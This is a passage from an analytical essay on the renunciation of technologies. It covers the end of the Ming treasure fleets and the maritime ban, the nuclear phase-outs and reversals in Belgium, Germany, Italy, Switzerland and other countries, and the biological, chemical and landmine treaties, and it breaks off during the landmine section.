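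They abolished the post of Commandant of Sea-going Vessels within months and later dismissed the troops attached to it. On the pretext of fighting pirates, they had seagoing ships broken up or converted into "fast boats" that could not sail in deep water. They stopped sending tax grain to Beijing by sea and moved the sailors to river transport. They also cancelled most official production and buying of silk, porcelain and ironware and recalled the eunuchs who had supervised it, which left a future fleet with little to sell.

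Earlier emperors had sent ships partly to take foreign envoys home. The officials now sent envoys only as far as Malacca, on the Malay Peninsula, and told them to change ships there. They also allowed fewer than a dozen people from each mission to travel on to the capital, and in 1437 they told the kingdom of Champa, in what is now southern and central Vietnam, to send missions every three years instead of every year.

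The financial changes went furthest. The officials audited the palace, took over the treasuries from the eunuchs and ended the eunuchs' direct access to government revenue. In 1436 they gave the emperor his own income by converting 15 per cent of the empire's tax grain into silver. In 1442 the court opened a separate national treasury under the Ministry of Revenue to handle most other income. An emperor who wanted a fleet would now have to pay for it from his own income or ask officials for the money.

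The evidence for the shipbreaking is limited. The court chronicle records it only in Zhejiang province, though Siu treats this as a sign of a wider effort. Coastal guards kept their ships for patrols, so the dynasty still had some naval force.

A determined government could probably have rebuilt the fleet. *Fir and Empire*, a history of Chinese forestry, describes how the Song dynasty cut its navy to little more than small detachments after conquering southern China in 979, and gave naval development a low priority for more than a century. When Jurchen armies invaded from the north in 1127, the Song started rebuilding almost at once, and in 1132 they ordered 980 warships. They had some advantages over the Ming. Most of their ships were much smaller than Zheng He's largest, and they could commandeer more than 600 merchant vessels, whereas the maritime ban must have left the Ming with fewer.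 Ming shipyards may also have lost some of the tacit knowledge needed to build the biggest hulls. But the Ming had less reason to rebuild, because no enemy comparable to the Jurchens threatened them from the sea in the decades after 1435.

### The story of the destroyed records

According to a well-known story, officials destroyed the records of the voyages so that nobody could repeat them. Siu accepts a version in which the Chenghua emperor (reigned 1465–1487) asked for advice about new voyages, and some senior officials ordered the government archives on Zheng He destroyed to dissuade him. The source for this version is Yan Congjian, a Ming writer who compiled his book in the 1570s, about a century after the supposed event.

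The encyclopedia article *Zheng He* offers a more ordinary explanation, that the records were probably scattered among several departments. Official Ming records give Zheng He very little space, according to Sixth Tone's *The forgotten legacy of China's greatest explorer*, and court historians dismissed his expeditions as ruinously expensive. That opinion could explain why they wrote little about him, without any plot.

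The story may be true, but any destruction of records under Chenghua happened at least thirty years after officials had dismantled the fleet. It could have helped to block a revival, but it could not have ended the voyages. Knowledge of the routes also survived. Men who sailed with Zheng He left written accounts, a book of sailing directions was printed in 1537, and a seventeenth-century encyclopedia reproduced part of his charts.

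### The attempted revival of 1439–49

Zhengtong took an interest in the sea while officials were still governing for him. In 1439 he ordered a new seagoing ship for a mission from Bengal because one of its envoys, who was Chinese, had asked for it. Three months later he wanted to build another for envoys from Ryukyu, an island kingdom south of Japan. Officials objected, so he instead gave the envoys one of three ships that the government of Fujian province already owned. The next month the provincial government complained about the cost of entertaining the envoys.

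He had more freedom after he took power in 1442. Envoys from Siam and Java came more often, and he sent his own missions to Champa and Sumatra. In 1446 he planned to punish a high-ranking official for delivering a ship late to the Ryukyu envoys, which Siu thinks would have been impossible a few years earlier.

Siu infers from these events that Zhengtong meant to restart the great voyages. Zhengtong may have meant to, but he revived only diplomacy and trade with one ship at a time, and ships were hard to get because so few remained.

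In 1449 the Mongols defeated the emperor's army and captured him. Under a new emperor, officials immediately restored the limits on maritime trade, and the danger on the northern border gave them a better excuse for refusing to fund voyages. The Mongol threat helped keep the voyages from resuming, although it had not been the main reason they ended. Some later emperors and eunuchs also tried to start voyages, but officials blocked them every time.

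### How the maritime ban wore away

The ban on private sailing began to weaken as the state voyages ended. In its strict form, it had forbidden people to go abroad without permission, build oceangoing ships or trade with foreigners, and offenders risked execution and the banishment of their families. It was introduced partly for security, because followers of the first emperor's defeated rivals had fled to sea and joined Japanese pirates.

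In 1431 the government of Zhejiang asked the court to let coastal people fish at sea. The Xuande emperor, whose last fleet had not yet left the Chinese coast, refused. In 1437, when officials were running the government, the court granted the same request from South Zhili, the region around Nanjing. Siu argues that a court without trading fleets no longer had a monopoly to protect, while local governments wanted the business that an open coast would bring. Permission to fish also gave people a lawful reason to be at sea, which made smuggling easier.

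Most of the smuggling cases that Siu found between 1368 and 1529 involved local officials or military officers. These cases include only people who were caught, and the court may have cared more about corrupt officers than small-time smugglers. But Ch'oe Pu, a Korean who was shipwrecked on the coast in 1488, described merchants who regularly went overseas and sold foreign goods in public.

The court reissued the ban in 1449, 1459 and 1460, because it was already fighting the Mongols and wanted peace on the coast. Piracy was growing along with smuggling, and in late 1449 a rebel named Huang Xiaoyang besieged the southern port of Guangzhou with more than 300 seagoing ships. Provincial officials kept working against the ban, and got coastal shipping legalised in Fujian in 1452 and in Zhejiang in 1472. Between the 1490s and the 1510s they also persuaded the court to let foreign merchants trade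 in Guangdong. Private voyages overseas remained illegal, but each concession made them easier to disguise.

Restrictions grew harsher after two rival Japanese delegations fought at the port of Ningbo in 1523. The court banned two-masted ships in 1525 and even fishing boats in 1551. Enforcement was no more reliable than before. In the 1530s a senior minister from coastal Zhejiang blocked attempts to apply the ban. In the 1540s the court appointed Zhu Wan to suppress smuggling, then removed him over unauthorised killings just as he was making progress.

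Smugglers who could not trade turned to raiding. From 1548 until the 1560s, bands of pirates attacked the coast. Many were Chinese, though people at the time called them Japanese, and several of their leaders had once been legitimate merchants. By then many officials at court thought the ban was causing the piracy. In 1567, under a new emperor and at the urging of Fujian's governor, the court began to license private voyages to everywhere except Japan, and piracy then fell sharply.

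### How long each decision lasted

| Decision | Dates | Length | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension after the palace fire | 1421–24 | Just under 3 years | New state voyages, though the sixth fleet still sailed |
| Hongxi's cancellation | 1424–30 | Just under 6 years | State voyages |
| Final end of the state fleets | 1435–1644 | 209 years, until the dynasty fell | Large overseas fleets run by the court |
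| Maritime ban | 1371–1567 | 196 years in law | Private overseas sailing and trade |

The end of the state fleets was a renunciation, because the Ming state could have kept sending them but chose to stop, and nobody ever reversed that choice. It does not fully meet the stricter standard, which requires that whoever gave up the technology also stood to profit from it. The emperors stood to profit, but the people who had been paying for the voyages made the lasting decision on behalf of a child emperor.

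The maritime ban forbade subjects to trade overseas, but the court sent out its own fleets between 1405 and 1433, so the ban only restricted seafaring. It lasted 196 years but was effective for less time. The first concession on fishing came after 66 years, coastal shipping in Fujian became legal after 81, and smuggling was common for most of the remaining years.

Neither figure matches the three centuries without exploration ships that Kevin Kelly gives in his list of prohibitions. The AI Impacts estimate that ending the voyages delayed colonialism by about 50 years assumes that the fleets were leading towards something like European expansion, but *Fir and Empire* calls the comparison with Europe's age of discovery "positively misleading". The fleets used force and set up some outposts in Southeast Asia, according to The China Project, but they did not lead to settler colonies.

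China never gave up oceangoing ships. After the state fleets stopped, Chinese merchants kept sailing to Southeast Asia, illegally at first and then, from 1567, with licences. Schottenhammer points out that China was a military power at sea only briefly, mainly under the Yuan and early Ming, but had been a commercial one since at least the early Song, some four centuries before Zheng He.

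## Nuclear power after Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear power is the best-documented case of countries giving up a technology after a disaster. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread across much of Europe. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, and three reactors melted down. Swissinfo's *Why climate change and wars are reviving interest in nuclear energy* reports that more than 150,000 people were displaced. After each accident some governments adopted a phase-out, a law or policy that closes existing plants on a schedule and usually bans new ones.

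Austria, Sweden and Denmark turned against nuclear power before Chernobyl. Austrians voted on it in 1978 and Swedes in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

### Nine countries

| Country | Trigger | Decision | Power reactors closed | Exceptions and delays | Repeal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Dispute over opening its first plant | 1978 referendum and ban (before Chernobyl) | None; the finished plant never opened | Imports electricity from countries with reactors | None | Ban in force |
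| Sweden | Three Mile Island | 1980 referendum, then a 2010 closing date (before Chernobyl) | 6 of 12 | Closing date dropped | Ban on new reactors lifted from 2011, remaining limits on number and sites from 2024 | Six running, more planned |
| Denmark | Public opposition | 1985 parliamentary resolution (before Chernobyl) | None; it never had any | None | None | No reactors; a study ordered in May 2025 was due in 2026 |
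| Italy | Chernobyl, then Fukushima | Referendums in 1987 and 2011 | 3; a fourth had closed in 1982 | Imports nuclear electricity | Law passed September 2026 | Government writing the rules; no reactor authorised |
| Germany | Greens in government, then Fukushima | Laws of 2002 and 2011 | 19 since 2002 | 2010 extension, soon cancelled; 15 extra weeks for the last three | None | No power reactors running |
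| Belgium | Greens in government | 2003 law | 5 of 7 | Ten more years for three reactors, then for two others | May 2025 | State negotiating to buy all seven |
| Switzerland | Fukushima | Government decision in 2011, referendum in 2017 | 1 of 5, because of cost | Existing reactors may run while safe | Parliament voted for it in June 2026 | Ban in force; referendum on 28 February 2027 |
| Taiwan | Fukushima, then the 2016 election | Phase-out by 2025 | All 6 | Voters struck the deadline from the law in 2018, but closures went on | Law of May 2025 allows longer licences | No reactors running |
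| Japan | Fukushima | Near-total shutdown; 2012 plan to end nuclear power in the 2030s | 21 for good, including all six at Fukushima Daiichi | Restarts from 2015 | Plan dropped after the December 2012 election | Some running, many still suspended |

The countries differed widely in how much they gave up. Denmark had no nuclear power plants to close. Austria had a finished plant at Zwentendorf, but 50.5 per cent of voters opposed starting it. The Swiss ban covers only new plants, so at present it is closer to a restriction than to giving up nuclear power. Japan never adopted a lasting rule against nuclear power. Its reactors stopped for safety checks, and GRS's *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Germany's reactor-safety organisation, still lists 19 of them as suspended.

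Countries that gave up reactors could also keep using nuclear electricity by importing it. Italy became one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from nuclear plants in neighbouring countries, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The imports were legal, but they let Italians avoid some of the drawbacks of giving up their own reactors.

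Sweden's reactor closures did not closely follow its laws on nuclear power. The government forced two reactors at Barsebäck to close, in 1999 and 2005. Parliament then lifted the ban on new reactors in 2010, by 174 votes to 172. Between 2015 and 2020 the owners closed four more reactors because they were losing money, twice as many as had closed under the phase-out.

### Belgium

Belgium built four reactors at Doel and three at Tihange, which together produced about 60 per cent of the country's electricity in the early 2000s (Turki 2026, *Belgium seeks nationalization of nuclear power plants*). In January 2003 a coalition that included the Greens passed a law that banned new reactors and limited the existing ones to 40 years. This was seventeen years after Chernobyl, and there had been no recent accident. The first closure was not due until 2015, so later governments would have to carry out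 all the closures.

| Reactor | Closing year under the 2003 law | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Doel 1 | 2015 | Closed February 2025 |
| Doel 2 | 2015 | Closed at the end of 2025 |
| Tihange 1 | 2015 | Closed September 2025 |
| Doel 3 | 2022 | Closed September 2022 |
| Tihange 2 | 2023 | Closed January 2023 |
| Doel 4 | 2025 | Running, with permission until 2035 |
| Tihange 3 | 2025 | Running, with permission until 2035 |

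Parliament began to weaken the law before any reactor had closed. Amendments in 2013 and 2015 gave the three oldest reactors ten more years each but left in place the ban on new plants and the closing dates of the other four.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, gas and electricity prices surged, and the Belgian government asked Electrabel, which ran the reactors, to keep the newest two going until 2035. The final agreement, described in World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026), split their ownership equally between the state and Engie, Electrabel's French parent. Engie also paid the state €15 billion to take over responsibility for its nuclear waste. Each reactor was offline for about three months in 2025 for an overhaul and inspection before it could keep running.

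Belgium closed two large reactors on schedule during the same crisis. Doel 3 shut down seven months after the invasion of Ukraine, and Tihange 2 four months later. A twenty-year-old law still required the closures, even as ministers negotiated to keep open two other reactors with slightly more combined capacity.

Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out after the 2024 election, in which parties that favoured nuclear power gained at the expense of the Greens, according to S&P Global's *Belgian parliament approves new nuclear capacity, life extensions* (2025). Mathieu Bihet, then a member of parliament, introduced the repeal bill that July and became energy minister in the coalition formed the following January. On 15 May 2025 the lower house passed the bill by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. The new law removed both the phase-out and the ban on new reactors, 22 years after parliament had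 adopted them.

Two more reactors still closed after the vote, Tihange 1 in September and Doel 2 at the end of the year. The vote had not changed their schedule, and Engie did not want to extend them. The company had moved its new Belgian investment to renewables and gas in 2021, and its chief executive called running even the newest two reactors beyond 2035 "unthinkable". Later accounts still give 2035 as the end date for those two, and the government still aims to extend them by another ten years, although S&P Global reported in 2025 that the vote had already extended them to 2045.

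A second price shock came in 2026, when war in Iran and the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz cut supplies of oil and gas. Pacheco reports in *Belgium reopens the nuclear door in high-stakes deal with Engie* that Belgian electricity prices had risen by more than 50 per cent by the end of April. On 30 April the government signed a letter of intent to buy Engie's whole Belgian nuclear business, including all seven reactors, the staff, and the duty to dismantle the plants and deal with the waste. The plan also suspends dismantling of the five closed reactors.

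The government and the plants' owner missed target dates of 1 October and 4 November for a deal. They still disagreed about the price and set a new date of 12 December. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws to forcibly nationalise the plants if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). The Belgian parliament could repeal the ban in one afternoon, but more than a year later the government still has no deal with the owner.

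### Italy's two refusals

In Italy's first referendum on nuclear power, in November 1987, voters repealed provisions that helped the state to find sites for reactors and to pay the towns that accepted them. De Rougemont and Debiez (2026) give the majority as 80.6 per cent in *Phasing out nuclear power*, an article for an anti-nuclear newsletter. Voters were not directly asked whether the country should close its plants, but politicians took the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and the last two plants shut in 1990.

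About twenty years later Silvio Berlusconi's government planned to return to nuclear power and arranged with France to buy four large reactors. After the Fukushima accident the government suspended its plans for at least a year, but a referendum was already on the way, and 94 per cent of voters rejected new reactors in June 2011, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026). The accident renewed a refusal that Italian politicians had been close to ending.

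Giorgia Meloni's government, in office since 2022, is trying again. Its bill passed the Chamber of Deputies in June 2026 by 155 votes to 86 and the Senate on 23 September by 81 to 51. The law gives ministers 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites. It does not authorise any plant or specify where one could be built, as Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) points out. Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from its first nuclear programme.

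### Germany

Germany adopted its phase-out in 2002, under a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. In 2010 a centre-right government led by Angela Merkel extended the lives of the 17 remaining reactors by an average of 12 years. This looked much like the erosion of Belgium's phase-out, and it might have continued the same way without Fukushima.

Merkel suspended the extension within days of the accident and ordered the seven oldest reactors offline. An eighth was already out of service, and none of the eight ever ran again. In June 2011 the German parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close the other nine by the end of 2022. All the main parties now supported a phase-out, including those that had weakened it nine months before, so an election was unlikely to threaten the new dates.

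Because of the 2022 energy crisis, the German government let its last three reactors run past the end of December, but only for fifteen weeks, until 15 April 2023. Belgium extended two reactors by ten years, although it faced a shock of similar size and had depended less on Russian gas. Green parties sat in both governments, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference.

The German case also meets the stricter standard for a renunciation, because the owners stood to profit from continuing. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion, mainly for electricity they could no longer sell and for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. By the time the last plants closed, though, the companies had been planning for the closures for years and showed little interest in continuing.

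The Christian Democrats campaigned in early 2025 for reopening closed nuclear plants. De Rougemont and Debiez attribute the failure of this attempt to public opposition (150,000 signatures were collected in a few days), the refusal of the Social Democrats, and the advanced state of dismantling. The first two could change at another election, but continued dismantling makes reopening harder every year. In October 2025, demolition crews blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria.

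### What voters have told pollsters

Opinion has moved towards nuclear power in several of these countries, but few pollsters have asked the same question repeatedly.

| Place and date | Question | More favourable to nuclear power | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, June 2011 (referendum) | New reactors | 6% | 94% |
| Italy, June 2021 | Reconsidering nuclear energy | About 33% | Not given |
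| Italy, June 2026 | Next-generation plants | About 55% | Not given |
| Switzerland, 2017 (referendum) | Energy law that banned new plants | 42% | 58% |
| Switzerland, September 2024 | Government plan to lift the ban | 53% | Not given |
| Switzerland, 2025 | "Stop the Blackout" initiative | 46% | Not given |
| Switzerland, spring 2026 | The same initiative | 55% | Not given |
| Switzerland, spring 2026 | Parliament's proposal to lift the ban | 50% | 44% |
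| Germany, April 2023 | Closing the last reactors | 59% thought it wrong | 34% thought it right |
| European Union, 2024 | Effect of nuclear energy on life over the next 20 years | 56% positive | 35% negative |

The Italian figures probably exaggerate the change because the 2021 and 2026 polls used different questions. A person may like the idea of a new, safer kind of reactor without wanting to reopen the old argument about nuclear power. The nine-point rise in support for the Swiss initiative is better evidence because the question stayed the same. However, the initiative would both allow new plants and write security of electricity supply into the constitution, so some supporters may care mainly about security of supply.

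The Swiss figures for 2025 and 2026 come from surveys by gfs.bern, a research institute, which interviewed 1,015 voters for the latest one. SRF's *Atomkraft* gives the margin of error as 3.1 percentage points either way, so the lead of 50 to 44 is narrow. The association of Swiss electricity companies paid for the survey. It also belongs to the alliance campaigning to lift the ban, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). Urs Bieri of gfs.bern thought the country was still split roughly in half.

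Swiss voters will decide in February whether to lift the ban on new nuclear plants, because opponents of lifting it collected more than 131,800 signatures, well above the 50,000 required. Both sides talk mostly about winter electricity. Switzerland imported about a fifth of its electricity last winter, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026), and supporters of new reactors expect the gap to grow as old ones close. Opponents reply that solar panels already produce more than 2 terawatt-hours over the winter, compared with a gap of 6.8 terawatt-hours, and that spending money on reactors would slow the growth of solar.

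In 1990, four years after Chernobyl, Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants. It expired in 2000, and in 2003 voters refused to renew it. The present ban came only after Fukushima. It has no expiry date, so this time supporters of nuclear power had to get a law through parliament to lift it, and must now win a popular vote as well.

In Germany, by contrast, a majority of those polled in the month the last reactors closed opposed closing them. The reactors have not reopened, despite majority support.

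### What brought the reversals

Governments most often cite high energy prices to explain these decisions. The timing fits Belgium's agreement to extend two reactors, which followed the invasion of Ukraine, and its plan to buy the fleet, which followed the Hormuz blockade. It fits the other cases much less well. Belgium's repeal came between the two price shocks. The Swiss government published its draft law in August 2025 and Italy's cabinet approved its bill that October, both before the second shock. Sweden had lifted its ban on new reactors twelve years before the first.

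Prices may still have had a slower effect by changing what voters wanted. S&P Global attributes the fall in opposition to nuclear power in Belgium to the disruption after 2022 and to worries about the cost and reliability of renewables. In the Swiss survey, 45 per cent of people put a secure electricity supply first, ahead of climate protection and price. Supply can also fail without a war, as it did in Spain's large power cut of April 2025. Spain plans to close its seven reactors by 2035, and GRS notes that the power cut gave new momentum to proposals for keeping them. That November, the owners of the two reactors at Almaraz applied to run them until 2030, about three years longer than planned.

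Decisions to give up nuclear power or return to it have coincided with changes of government more closely than with anything else. Belgium's Greens helped to pass the phase-out, and a coalition without them repealed it. Sweden's ban ended under a centre-right government, and Meloni's government brought the question of nuclear power back to the Italian parliament. Japan's plan to give up nuclear power lasted three months, until the party that had written it lost an election. Taiwan's phase-out started when the Democratic Progressive Party won power in 2016. The main exception is Germany in 2011, where the accident was enough to make the same chancellor who had extended the reactors' lives close them.

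Climate policy has given supporters of nuclear power a much better argument than they had in 1987. However, it does not explain well when countries changed policy, because Germany in 2011 and Switzerland in 2017 adopted their phase-outs together with plans to cut emissions. Campaigners on both sides say they are protecting the climate. The climate argument seems to have made it easier for politicians to change their minds once they had another reason to do so.

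Data centres are a recent addition to the reasons for returning to nuclear power. Italy's government cites them, along with the electrification of homes and transport, as a reason to expect higher demand for electricity, but it had reopened the question of nuclear power in 2023, and Berlusconi's plans were older still. Their effect is clearer in the United States, where the planned restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island, next to the one that melted down, would supply Microsoft. But companies made that decision about a plant that had closed for financial reasons, so it is weak evidence of what ends a national ban.

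The time between an accident and a reversal has varied widely, and some countries have not reversed at all. Japan began restarting reactors four years after Fukushima, even though the accident happened there. Italy's parliament took 39 years from the first referendum to reverse course, after coming close once before. Germany has held to its decision for 15 years since Fukushima, and Austria's ban, which no accident prompted, has lasted 48. In Italy, support for new reactors is highest among the young, who have no memory of Chernobyl, so the passage of time probably has some effect.

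A change of government, often soon after a scare over energy supply, therefore best explains when countries reversed their decisions. The state of their reactors mostly determined what they could do next.

### Closed, suspended and demolished

A new government can most easily keep a reactor that is still running. Keeping Belgium's two remaining reactors took an agreement with the owner, a safety file and a summer of work. A reactor that has stopped but is intact is the next easiest to bring back. Japan left most of its reactors standing after 2011, so later governments could restart reactors instead of building new ones.

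A reactor can sometimes return to service even after decommissioning has begun. In August 2025 the Palisades plant in Michigan became the first in the United States to go from decommissioning back to operating status. Its fuel had been removed, but its main equipment was still there. Demolition would rule out a return, which is presumably why Belgium wants to suspend it before agreeing on a price. Ming officials likewise relied on destruction to prevent a return when they broke up the fleet.

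Countries that give up nuclear power find it harder to keep skilled staff than buildings. When there is no work, operators, inspectors and specialist welders retire or move to other industries, taking their tacit knowledge with them. This is one reason Belgium's letter of intent includes the staff. Italy no longer has working reactors to train people on, and its new law calls for a new safety authority and training programmes. Denmark's energy minister, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear*, said the country had no recent experience and did not know whether its authorities could handle an accident.

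A country that has given up nuclear power can still return to it. Poland, which has never had a nuclear power plant, plans to open its first in 2036 with American contractors. Its schedule is a fair guide for a country with no reactors left to restart, which would need about a decade of preparation and building after its politicians agreed. That country would hold at least one election, and perhaps two, before the plant opened.

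Physical closure explains only part of why phase-outs last. Engie has intact reactors and trained people, and the law now permits it to use them, but it still wants to leave. An owner that has spent years preparing to close its plants has arranged its finances and plans around closure. Mark Nelson, a nuclear engineer and consultant who welcomed the Belgian repeal, warned that finding a new operator or persuading Engie to change course would be "a nasty battle".

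### How a halt keeps costs high

Building new reactors is expensive partly because so few people have recently built any. Economists often describe the effect of practice with a learning curve, in which the cost of one more unit falls by a fixed fraction each time the total number ever built doubles:

*C(N) = C₁ × N^(−b)*

Here *C₁* is the cost of the first unit, *C(N)* is the cost of unit number *N*, and *b* measures how quickly builders learn. If *b* is 0.152, each doubling of *N* cuts the cost by 10 per cent. The twentieth reactor then costs 10 per cent less than the tenth, and the fortieth 10 per cent less than the twentieth. When a country stops building reactors, *N* stops growing and the saving stops growing with it.

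This learning can also reverse, because builders forget. Suppose a country loses 5 per cent of its accumulated experience every year in which it builds nothing. After twenty years it has about 36 per cent left, a loss of roughly one and a half doublings, and its next reactor costs about 17 per cent more than its last. These rates are only illustrative, but high costs do discourage orders, and without orders builders don't get the practice that would bring costs down.

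The recent European record fits this account. Work on Flamanville 3 in France began in 2007, with completion planned for 2012, but the reactor reached the grid only at the end of 2024, the first in France to do so since 1999. Finland's Olkiluoto 3, of the same type, took more than 16 years. Two more reactors of this type, which the French company EDF helped to build at Taishan in China, took nine years, according to Swissinfo. China had never stopped building reactors, and its suppliers and crews were in practice. The Chinese builders could also learn from mistakes made in Finland and France, and they worked under different rules and at different wages, so practice explains some unknown part of the difference in construction time.

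The older French record is a serious problem for the theory. France built dozens of similar reactors in quick succession during the 1970s and 1980s, and by most estimates the cost per kilowatt rose. Larger designs and stricter safety rules can raise costs by more than builders' experience lowers them. Korzekwa also blames regulation, along with a shortage of orders, for ending the early fall in US costs. A country that repealed its ban and ordered ten reactors might therefore find the tenth no cheaper than the first.

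When one country stops building reactors, builders elsewhere keep learning. China has 29 reactors under construction, and South Korean builders have won a contract for two in the Czech Republic. A country that returns to nuclear power can buy designs and some of the expertise from abroad, but local firms still have to pour the concrete and local inspectors have to approve it.

Solar panel makers gained a lot of experience while reactor builders were out of practice. Switzerland closed its Mühleberg reactor in 2019 because the necessary upgrades cost too much, and lost about 5 per cent of its electricity. Solar power now supplies about 10 per cent of the country's electricity, according to de Rougemont and Debiez. A reactor begun today has to compete with alternatives that hardly existed when voters turned against the older reactors.

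Small modular reactors, which a factory would make in series and ship to the site, are meant to let builders learn from repetition again. Industry estimates for a 300-megawatt unit run from €3 billion to €6 billion, or €10,000 to €20,000 per kilowatt, excluding grid connections. The first ones would therefore be expensive, but supporters are counting on costs falling once dozens have been built. The first American project, for six units in Idaho, ended in 2023 when the expected costs grew too high.

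### Reversal on paper

The anti-nuclear movement has a good argument that the phase-outs are not over. De Rougemont and Debiez argue that changing a law produces no electricity, that Meloni's government in Italy has found no investors for its small reactors, and that Engie does not want the extensions Belgium is offering. They think the delays and overruns in France and Britain help the movement more than anything else could. Giuseppe Onufrio of Greenpeace Italy calls the nuclear debate a diversion that protects the gas industry.

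They are campaigners, but some people who welcome the new laws make some of the same points. Michele Governatori, an adviser at the Italian think tank ECCO, approved of having rules for nuclear power and expected them to reveal "the limited interest of private investors". The Swiss alliance for lifting the ban also says that lifting it does not mean anyone will build a plant.

The record on new construction supports them so far. None of the nine countries has completed a reactor begun after a reversal. Sweden has had the longest time, but sixteen years after its parliament voted to allow new reactors, GRS still lists only planned ones there, two by 2033 and ten more by 2045. The Netherlands has no phase-out to overcome and has set aside €5 billion for two new reactors, but it has already admitted that it will miss its 2035 target.

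The argument is weaker for reactors that already exist. Reversals have had their largest effect where the plants still existed when the policy changed. Doel 4 and Tihange 3 have a combined capacity of about 2,200 megawatts, and they would have closed in 2025 without the 2023 agreement. Japan's restarted reactors are also generating electricity.

EDF, its subsidiary Nuward and several Italian firms hope to have a first small reactor running in Italy by 2035. The Swiss academy of sciences thinks a new plant in Switzerland could not connect to the grid before 2050. If Swiss voters lift the ban in February 2027, the wait for a new plant would be at least 23 years, more than twice as long as the ban lasted.

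## Banned weapons and suspended research

A country that closes its reactors is no worse off if its neighbours keep theirs, and can even buy their electricity, but a state that gives up a weapon may one day face an enemy that kept it. Governments have tried to reduce this risk through agreements with their rivals. Scientists have also agreed among themselves not to do certain experiments, sometimes before any law required it.

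### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States, which had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War, would destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. Bill Joy, who took this decision as his model, stressed the fear that others would cheaply copy the weapons. Nixon's advisers also doubted that the weapons were worth having, because their effects were slow and hard to predict and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option open and had to give way, but the country's defence did not depend on the weapons it gave up.

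The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors, largely because the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government, one of the treaty's main sponsors, secretly expanded its own programme at about the time it joined. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian pharmaceutical business, and at its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. In 1989 the head of a Soviet institute defected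 to Britain and described the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation, which had lasted for the treaty's first 17 years.

The treaty now has 189 members, and none has ever used its right to leave, as Finke found in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how treaties end. This is poor evidence that every member is keeping the ban. A state that wants biological weapons has little reason to leave, because leaving would reveal its plans and nobody inspects members.

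Diplomats spent several years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The American government still accuses Russia and North Korea of violations, and Russia accuses the United States. The treaty has no inspectorate to investigate these accusations.

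### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons had proved far more useful in war than biological ones, and governments put more effort into policing the ban on them. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors verified that all of it was destroyed. The United States was the last to finish destroying its stockpile, in July 2023.

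Inspectors can check declared stocks much more easily than they can find hidden ones. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017 and had dropped chlorine. In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Less than six months later somebody used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. OPCW laboratories have found riot-control gas, which the treaty forbids as a method of warfare, in samples from the front in Ukraine.

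Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none ever has. Most known violations came to light because somebody used the weapons. A government that made a small stock and left it in storage might still escape notice.

The inspections were still useful. The OPCW's laboratories identified the Salisbury poison within weeks, whereas the argument over the Sverdlovsk deaths lasted thirteen years. Exposure also led to some penalties for the accused. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and declined to re-elect Russia to the organisation's executive council in 2023. These penalties are mild for using nerve agents, but the biological treaty has no body that could impose them.

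### The landmine treaty loses five members

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on or comes near them, and they can go on killing long after a war. By the mid-1990s UN talks had produced only modest limits, because every state had to agree, including the heaviest users. So Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to write a complete ban outside the UN system. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed the treaty in December 1997, and it took effect in March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty. Members had four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land. So far 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

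Moving that quickly meant going ahead without Russia, China and the United States, which never joined. Some states on Russia's border gave up their mines while Russia kept its own.

Five of those states have now left, which *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

| Country | Bound from | Gave notice | Left | Years bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
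| Lithuania | November 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 22 |
| Estonia | November 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 21 |
| Latvia | January 2006 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 20 |
| Finland | July 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 13½ |
| Poland | June 2013 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 12½ |

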